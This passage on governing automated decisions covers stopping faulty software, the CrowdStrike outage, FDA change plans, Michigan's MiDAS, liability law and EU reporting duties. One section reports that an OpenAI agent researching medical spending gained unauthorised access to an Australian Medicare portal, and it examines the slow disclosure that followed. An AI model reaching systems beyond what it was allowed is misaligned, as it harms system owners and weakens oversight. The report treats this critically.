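Real refusal rates vary more than chance would suggest, so the agency should test the rule on last year's figures before using it. If the rule would have been triggered on 30 ordinary days, staff will soon learn to restart the software without investigating. The SEC suggested early warnings that alert a broker as it approaches a limit. The agency could similarly have a caseworker read 20 refusals when the refusal rate reaches 11.5%, and stop the refusals when it reaches 13%.

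A false alarm under this rule needs fairly few staff to handle. The software refuses about 120 of the 1,000 claims each day, and a caseworker decides 20 a day, so six caseworkers can handle the refusals for as long as the stop lasts.

Stopping the software completely is much more disruptive. Caseworkers would have to handle all 1,000 daily claims, which takes 50 people. If only ten are free, 800 claims a day go unanswered, and a ten-day stop leaves 8,000 people waiting. The ten caseworkers then need another eight weeks to clear the backlog after the software restarts. The smaller fault would have wrongly refused 18 people a day, so a complete stop could easily do more harm than the fault.

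A partial stop won't always be enough. If the software might be approving dangerous prescriptions, the clinic has to hold approvals too, and its doctors need time to take over. Organisations that dismiss the people who did the work can't hand it back to them. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a cyberattack forces a hospital back to manual procedures, it relies on them for an average of more than 24 days, so a plan for manual work may need to cover several weeks.

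An agency that gives nearly all 5,000 claims to the software should therefore keep sending a random 250 to caseworkers. This keeps about a dozen people practised at deciding claims. Their decisions also help explain an alarm. If caseworkers are refusing more claims that week too, the claims have probably changed and the software may be fine. The agency should rehearse stopping the software and decide in advance whose claims caseworkers will take first, such as those of people with no other income.

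### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes

Many errors start with an update, so an organisation should treat a changed system as a new deployment. The July 2024 failure of Falcon, a program that protects computers from attacks, is an example, although AI did not cause it. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), Falcon contains AI models, but the faulty file belonged to a separate part of the product with fixed matching rules.

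In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature whose definition listed 21 pieces of information, while the program supplied only 20. In every test, and in the first few files that used the feature, the rules accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July a new file required a specific value for that piece. The program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it was designed on the assumption that the program supplied all 21 pieces.

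According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

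Withdrawing the file protected only computers that hadn't yet received it. Someone had to repair each crashed machine by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of the usual number back online.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The disrupted services included 239 that directly affect patient care, such as systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Of the hospital services whose recovery they timed, about 58% were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. They measured the outages over the internet, so the study can't show how many patients were harmed or how well staff coped. They note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their systems, and that medical errors become more likely when they have to.

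CrowdStrike then began releasing these files in stages, waiting after each stage to collect data and rolling back if there is a problem. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, it might have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Customers can now choose when and where they receive these files.

Waiting carries a risk, because a computer without the file was less protected against newly observed methods of attack. A company may reasonably move faster when an attack is under way. The length of each wait should also depend on how soon a fault would show, because a crash is obvious within minutes but a wrong dose may take weeks to notice.

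CrowdStrike classed the file as configuration data, not code. Similarly, AI providers may not count a reworded instruction to a language model or a new score threshold as a new version. Either can change thousands of decisions, so a deployer's contract should require the provider to give notice of both. A small change may need only the nightly test and a few days at low volume, but a new underlying model needs another silent trial and a return to the first stage.

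### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining of an AI model required one, makers would have a strong reason to leave old models in place. Congress therefore wrote *predetermined change control plans* into law in December 2022. Under such a plan, the FDA reviews a list of future changes together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission.

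The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control those risks.

| Change | What the maker does |
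|---|---|
| A minor fix that wouldn't have needed a submission anyway | Documents it |
| A retraining that the plan describes and that passes the plan's tests | Documents and releases it, with no new submission |
| A retraining that the plan describes but that fails the tests | Records it and doesn't release it |
| A significant change outside the plan | Probably needs a new submission before release |

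The third row comes from the guidance as described in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but a maker can't freely depart from a plan once the FDA has authorised it. The FDA says a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. It also recommends that the label mention the plan and that makers tell users about updates, for instance through a version history.

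Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan for updates works. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the targets set for the original device. The maker also had to show that the update did no worse than the previous version in particular groups of patients. Using both tests is sensible because the original targets prevent a gradual decline. If each version only had to be within two percentage points of the last, accuracy could fall by ten points over five updates, even though every one had passed.

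Most makers still apply without a plan for future changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. More than half of the plans were for radiology devices. One likely reason so few makers use them is that they have to foresee the changes when they apply. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this problem with a proposal to allow such plans for medical devices in the EU.

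Devices built on another company's language model are especially hard to plan for because that company may change the model on its own schedule. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering options ranging from internal documentation to authorisation before each change. These are only ideas for discussion. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invited comments until 19 October 2026 and states that it is not even draft guidance.

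Makers may also use one language model to judge whether another has improved. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes that clinicians evaluate any update an AI judge has selected. That seems prudent, since early studies suggest that judges from different model families share some errors, so a second AI judge may not catch the first's mistakes.

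A hospital still has to check an authorised update on its own patients, because the update can change both the model's accuracy and the alert threshold that suits those patients.

### Finding and correcting the affected decisions

When an organisation finds a fault, it has to correct past decisions as well as future ones. To do so, it needs a log of every decision that records the software version, the information the software used, the output, any reviewer's changes, and every office that received the result.

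Suppose the fault affecting people with two employers lasted 30 days. The software decided 30,000 claims in that time, and about 1,500 came from this group. If the log records how many employers each claimant had, caseworkers can redo those 1,500 claims in a combined 75 working days. If it doesn't, they may have to reopen all 30,000, which would take a combined 1,500 working days.

With a language model, there may be no single field that identifies the people affected. In that case, the agency could run the corrected version on all 30,000 old claims and send every changed answer to a caseworker, who should also check a sample of the unchanged answers, as in a silent trial.

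The agency should suspend the effects of suspect decisions before it knows which are wrong. It can pause debt collection and resume benefits within a day, while making new decisions may take months. Some people will receive money they aren't entitled to, and the agency may not get all of it back. But if most of the suspect decisions are wrong, continuing to enforce them does far more damage than the overpayments.

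It should then write to everyone affected, including people who never complained, and decide their cases again without making them apply, because a remedy that people have to request will miss many of those who didn't appeal the first time. It also has to send the corrections to any tax office, collection firm or employer that acted on the original decision, and check that each has applied them.

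Michigan did much of this late. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. The software compared claimants' records with employers' and sent claimants questionnaires about discrepancies, often to online accounts they no longer checked. Failing to answer in time could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Its income from penalties rose, which could easily have been mistaken for success in catching fraud.

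The agency later re-examined its fraud findings from that period and found that about 44,000 were wrong. These made up 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. We can't credit the staff with the whole difference, since they may have handled different kinds of case, but their involvement clearly didn't make the findings reliable.

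The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015, but its review lasted until 2017, so some people spent two more years with a false finding against them. The state refunded about $21 million it had taken, but the refunds didn't compensate people for bankruptcies or homes lost in the meantime.

Claimants sued for compensation in September 2015. The state first argued that they had sued too late. After losing that argument, it argued that they couldn't claim damages from the state at all. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in July 2022, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. It covered only about 3,000 people.

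## Assigning responsibility for automated decisions

An organisation that relies on an automated system must decide separately who may approve each stage of deployment, who must act when something goes wrong, who pays for the harm, and who faces discipline. The State of Michigan paid the settlement over MiDAS, but the payment didn't determine who should have stopped the software or whether any official would lose their job over it.

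Policies often merge the four by calling one person "accountable". Staff can then reasonably disagree about whether she only signed the approval, whether they should phone her at night, or whether she will answer to the medical board if a patient dies.

### A responsibility table for a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts prescriptions for patients who are going home. It might divide the responsibility like this:

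| | Approves a stage | Acts when something goes wrong | Pays | Faces discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | No; supplies test results | Fixes the fault and warns every customer | Its share under the contract or product liability law | Regulator can fine it or withdraw the product |
| Hospital board | Only the end of prior review | Finds staff for manual work; tells patients | Usually first, through its insurer | Regulator can restrict the hospital; members can lose their seats |
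| Named clinical owner | Every stage, in writing | Stops the software within the hour | Rarely; the hospital covers her | Employer, or the medical board if she ignored a known danger |
| Reviewing clinician | No | Rejects the draft and reports any pattern | Rarely; the hospital covers her | Employer or medical board, for checks she had the means to make |
| Regulator | Allows the product on the market | Can order a halt or recall | Almost never | Answers to parliament and the courts |

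The board and the clinical owner both approve ending prior review, because from then on some errors will reach patients before anyone reads the prescription. The owner needs a deputy with the same power to stop the software, since it also runs while she is asleep or on holiday.

Nobody in this table checks whether the others do their jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code for developers of general-purpose AI models. The code separates risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the hospital, the board would provide oversight, the clinical owner would own the risk, and a safety team would monitor it. Internal auditors or an outside firm would provide assurance, because the owner shouldn't check her own work.

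*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside assessors use such a table for every stage of a system's life and interview the people listed in it about whether they did their part. The paper tests this on only two systems, a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The idea is still useful for a hospital, where an assessor could ask a night-shift doctor whom she would call if the software doubled every dose, and compare her answer with the table.

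The hospital must also update the table if it alters the software. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. This could happen to a hospital that reworks an adult prescribing tool for children. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing.

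### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even if she had little control over it. Her role is like that of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming her protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in an important tank, and the indirect reading was wrong. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had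 made the situation worse, but managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters, and designers had given the operators misleading instruments.

Safety certification can also shift blame to the human operator. Elish points out that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the plane crashes during the handover, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

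In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

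Operators don't always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents, and the technician had no way to see the fault. Elish therefore expects operators to become "crumple zones", taking the blame for a system's failure, mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is. She is also writing about public blame, not legal liability.

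A reviewing clinician can be blamed for an error that her hospital's staffing made more likely. Suppose the hospital gives her 500 drafts a day, or about 50 seconds each, and she approves a fatal dose. An investigator will find her signature in the patient's record within minutes, but the decision to employ one reviewer instead of six may be in a budget spreadsheet that no one thinks to request.

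### Why institutions need a name

If nobody is responsible for a danger, everyone can assume that someone else is dealing with it. In the Robodebt affair, nobody finalised a law firm's draft advice against income averaging. An official whose written duties included confirming that the debts were lawful would have had a strong personal reason to get the advice finished.

Britain's Senior Managers regime rests on this view. It began in banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It now covers insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve people for the most senior posts, and each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her, but it must prove that she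 didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken.

The bank TSB's 2018 move to a computer platform provided by a supplier shows how this works. Many customers couldn't use their accounts after the move, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he hadn't made sure the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. The case didn't involve AI, but a hospital executive who accepts an AI provider's test results without question would be making much the same mistake.

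The two views conflict mainly when the named person lacks control. The clinical owner can stop the software or demand more reviewers, so naming her is fair and probably useful. The reviewer should answer for a missed error only if she had the information, time and authority to catch it. If she lacked any of these, the hospital should look at whoever set up her job.

Personal responsibility has drawbacks even when the right person holds it. An owner who fears for her career may hide a near miss or reject software that would have helped patients. She may also spend more time documenting reasonable steps than taking them. The evidence that the British regime makes firms more careful is fairly weak. In an evaluation published in 2020, most firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority that behaviour had improved, but most would be reluctant to tell their own supervisor if it had not.

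### Precautions and the law of negligence

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the hospital or the provider failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused her injury. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, analyses the duty with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution for which

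B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Few precautions prevent all of the harm, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the harm it would prevent.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that one prescription renewal in 100,000 causes an injury valued at $200,000. An automatic dose check costs $50,000 a year and prevents all of these injuries, while a doctor's review costs $3 per renewal and prevents half of them.

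| Renewals a year | Expected harm | Cost of automatic check | Cost of doctor's review | Harm prevented by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one doctor) | $10,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 100,000 (one clinic) | $200,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 30 million (300 clinics) | $60 million | $50,000 | $90 million | $30 million |

The automatic check costs the same however many patients it protects, so it isn't worth buying for one doctor, but a clinic that left it out would look negligent, and so would a provider with 300 clinics as customers. This suggests that the provider should build the check once, instead of leaving 300 clinics to do it. Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider".

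Reviewing every renewal fails the test at any scale, because its cost grows as fast as the harm. But if one class of drugs is ten times as dangerous, reviewing those renewals prevents $10 of harm for every $3 spent. The formula therefore supports focusing doctors' time on the riskier drugs.

A warning changes the calculation too. Suppose a pharmacist reports that the software has a new fault that injures one patient in 1,000. At 400 renewals a day, the expected harm is $80,000 a day. Doctors could review every draft for $1,200 a day and prevent half of that harm, so a clinic that carried on unchanged would have little defence. If an organisation records warnings and ignores them, the records become evidence against it, which gives it a good reason to act.

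Courts rarely have such exact numbers. Htin gives the example of software that finds tumours from patterns no radiologist can see. If human senses cannot check its output, the burden of checking is in effect infinite, and the formula would excuse the hospital from doing so. That seems too generous, because the hospital could still have compared the software's past predictions with biopsy results or decided not to use it. Htin also warns that when nobody can explain why a model failed, a court may, in hindsight, infer carelessness from the accident itself.

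He proposes presuming that a developer was negligent if its system causes an unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would help patients who can't examine the software, but it could also reward good paperwork. A developer might complete every form in the standard and still release a system that misreads kidney tests, so a court should also examine the results of the developer's testing.

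The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require claimants to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers injury and property damage but not a wrongly refused benefit, so a Robodebt victim would gain little from it.

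### When the defendant blames the machine

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled that out, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

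The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, of which C$651 was damages. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, though its reasoning in this one is hard to fault. The small sum shows the limits of using lawsuits to make organisations careful. If a chatbot misled 1,000 passengers in the same way and only one sued, the airline would pay C$812 for about C$650,000 of harm. Regulators and class actions therefore matter most when software causes many people a small loss each.

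California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies a similar principle by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. A hospital could therefore blame the software's provider for a wrong dose, but couldn't argue that the software acted on its own. The law would help less in a dispute like the one over nH Predict, where the insurer denies that the program decides anything.

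### Licences and Utah's agreements

A medical board can discipline a doctor without waiting for a patient to prove a loss, and it can act before anyone is hurt. But it has power only over the people it licenses. If a software company's product prescribes badly, the board can question the doctor who supervised the product but cannot discipline the company, which has no medical licence.

Utah's pilots also depend on the state's power over professional conduct. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) explains that the state won't enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The state can resume enforcement if Doctronic breaks the terms.

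According to Holland & Knight, the three later agreements suspend only state administrative enforcement, and only for the service described and for the company and certain affiliated clinicians. Federal law still applies. The agreements don't protect anyone from lawsuits or change the professional standard of care, so an injured patient can sue a clinician whom the state has agreed not to discipline.

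The same agreements also clarify how each stage is approved. Nolla Health, for instance, needs the state's permission to reduce review of its acne prescriptions, and must first reach 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians without missing any case that required immediate escalation.

Holland & Knight also reports that Nolla's prescriptions identify the AI as their source and carry the overseeing prescriber's national identification number, so a pharmacist with a question knows whom to call. But in the last stage, physicians may read as few as 10% of cases, so a physician's number could appear on nine prescriptions she hasn't read for every one she has. If one of the unread prescriptions injures a patient, she could easily be blamed for it. Her contract should state that she is responsible for the sampling and the escalations, and that the company is responsible for the prescriptions nobody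 reads.

### Duties and reporting deadlines in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system has to do more than assign competent people to oversee it. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out its other duties:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, where it controls the data;
- suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk;
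- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Telling the provider first makes sense because the provider can warn its other customers. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

The provider then has to report to the authorities as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

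| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules for injuries. Under the omnibus that the European Union adopted in July 2026, a company that makes both a system and its underlying model generally reports to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include medical devices and AI systems used in courts.

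It is unclear how much of this applies today. The reporting article formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start in December 2027 at the earliest. A provider could plausibly argue that until then it has no high-risk system to report on. The deployer's duties in Article 26 clearly start when the rules on high-risk systems do.

### The Australian Medicare portal

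In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information accessed was aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

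The harm was therefore small, but the warning was slow to come. The dates below, in Australian time, come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
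| 11 September | The agency's staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI had sent the e-mail to an address for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and criticised the delay.

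On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail.

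His reason for waiting is understandable, and a deadline with several steps deals with it by letting a company send a first warning while it is still investigating. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report later (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

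If a 24-hour limit had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to warn Australia by about 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. A 15-day limit would have brought the warning forward by two weeks. Both limits start only when the company notices a breach, so neither would have shortened the first 54 days. To notice breaches sooner, the company needs better monitoring. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let it alert New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours.

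The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. An event like this one, with no injury or serious damage, would probably not count as a serious incident under the AI Act even if a high-risk system had caused it. The Act also requires the provider to report to a regulator, which may not be the organisation whose system was exposed. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a law should cover unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt. Services Australia took a day and a half to find the e-mail warning it, so the law should also require each agency to name a contact who will read warnings the same day.

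### Records an investigator needs

An investigator who arrives a year after a wrong prescription has to reconstruct what the software did and what the reviewer could have known. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can't show whether anyone looked at a particular case. The log that the hospital keeps for tracing faults can, if it includes the following for each case:

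| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether an update caused the error, and which other patients it affected |
| Input, as the software received it | Whether a test result was missing, late or misread |
| Output, as the reviewer saw it | Whether the error was visible on her screen |
| Reviewer's name and role | Whether she had the training and authority to reject it |
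| Time spent, and documents opened | Whether she had a real chance to check |
| Reason for an override | What she knew that the software didn't |

The hospital has to store each output, because a language model may give a different answer when someone runs the same input again. It should also record how many cases each reviewer had that day, so that if a reviewer spent only fifty seconds on a draft that led to a death, an investigator can see whether she was careless or her manager had assigned her too many cases to spend longer.

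Time records would help settle disputes like the one over how long Cigna's doctors spent on each denial. But they can mislead, since a doctor may leave a file open while she answers the phone, and they can also pressure staff to hurry. A hospital can limit that pressure by keeping individual times out of performance reviews and opening them only for an investigation.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many of these cases. In England a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of an injury, and Robodebt ran for more than three years before the government stopped it. The deployer's duty also covers only logs under its control. If the software runs on the provider's computers, the hospital's contract should guarantee access to the logs for as long as a patient could bring a claim.

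Repairing faulty software can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Under the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A hospital can't leave dangerous software running for investigators, so it should switch the software off first, then have the provider save a copy of the faulty version before anyone installs the repair.
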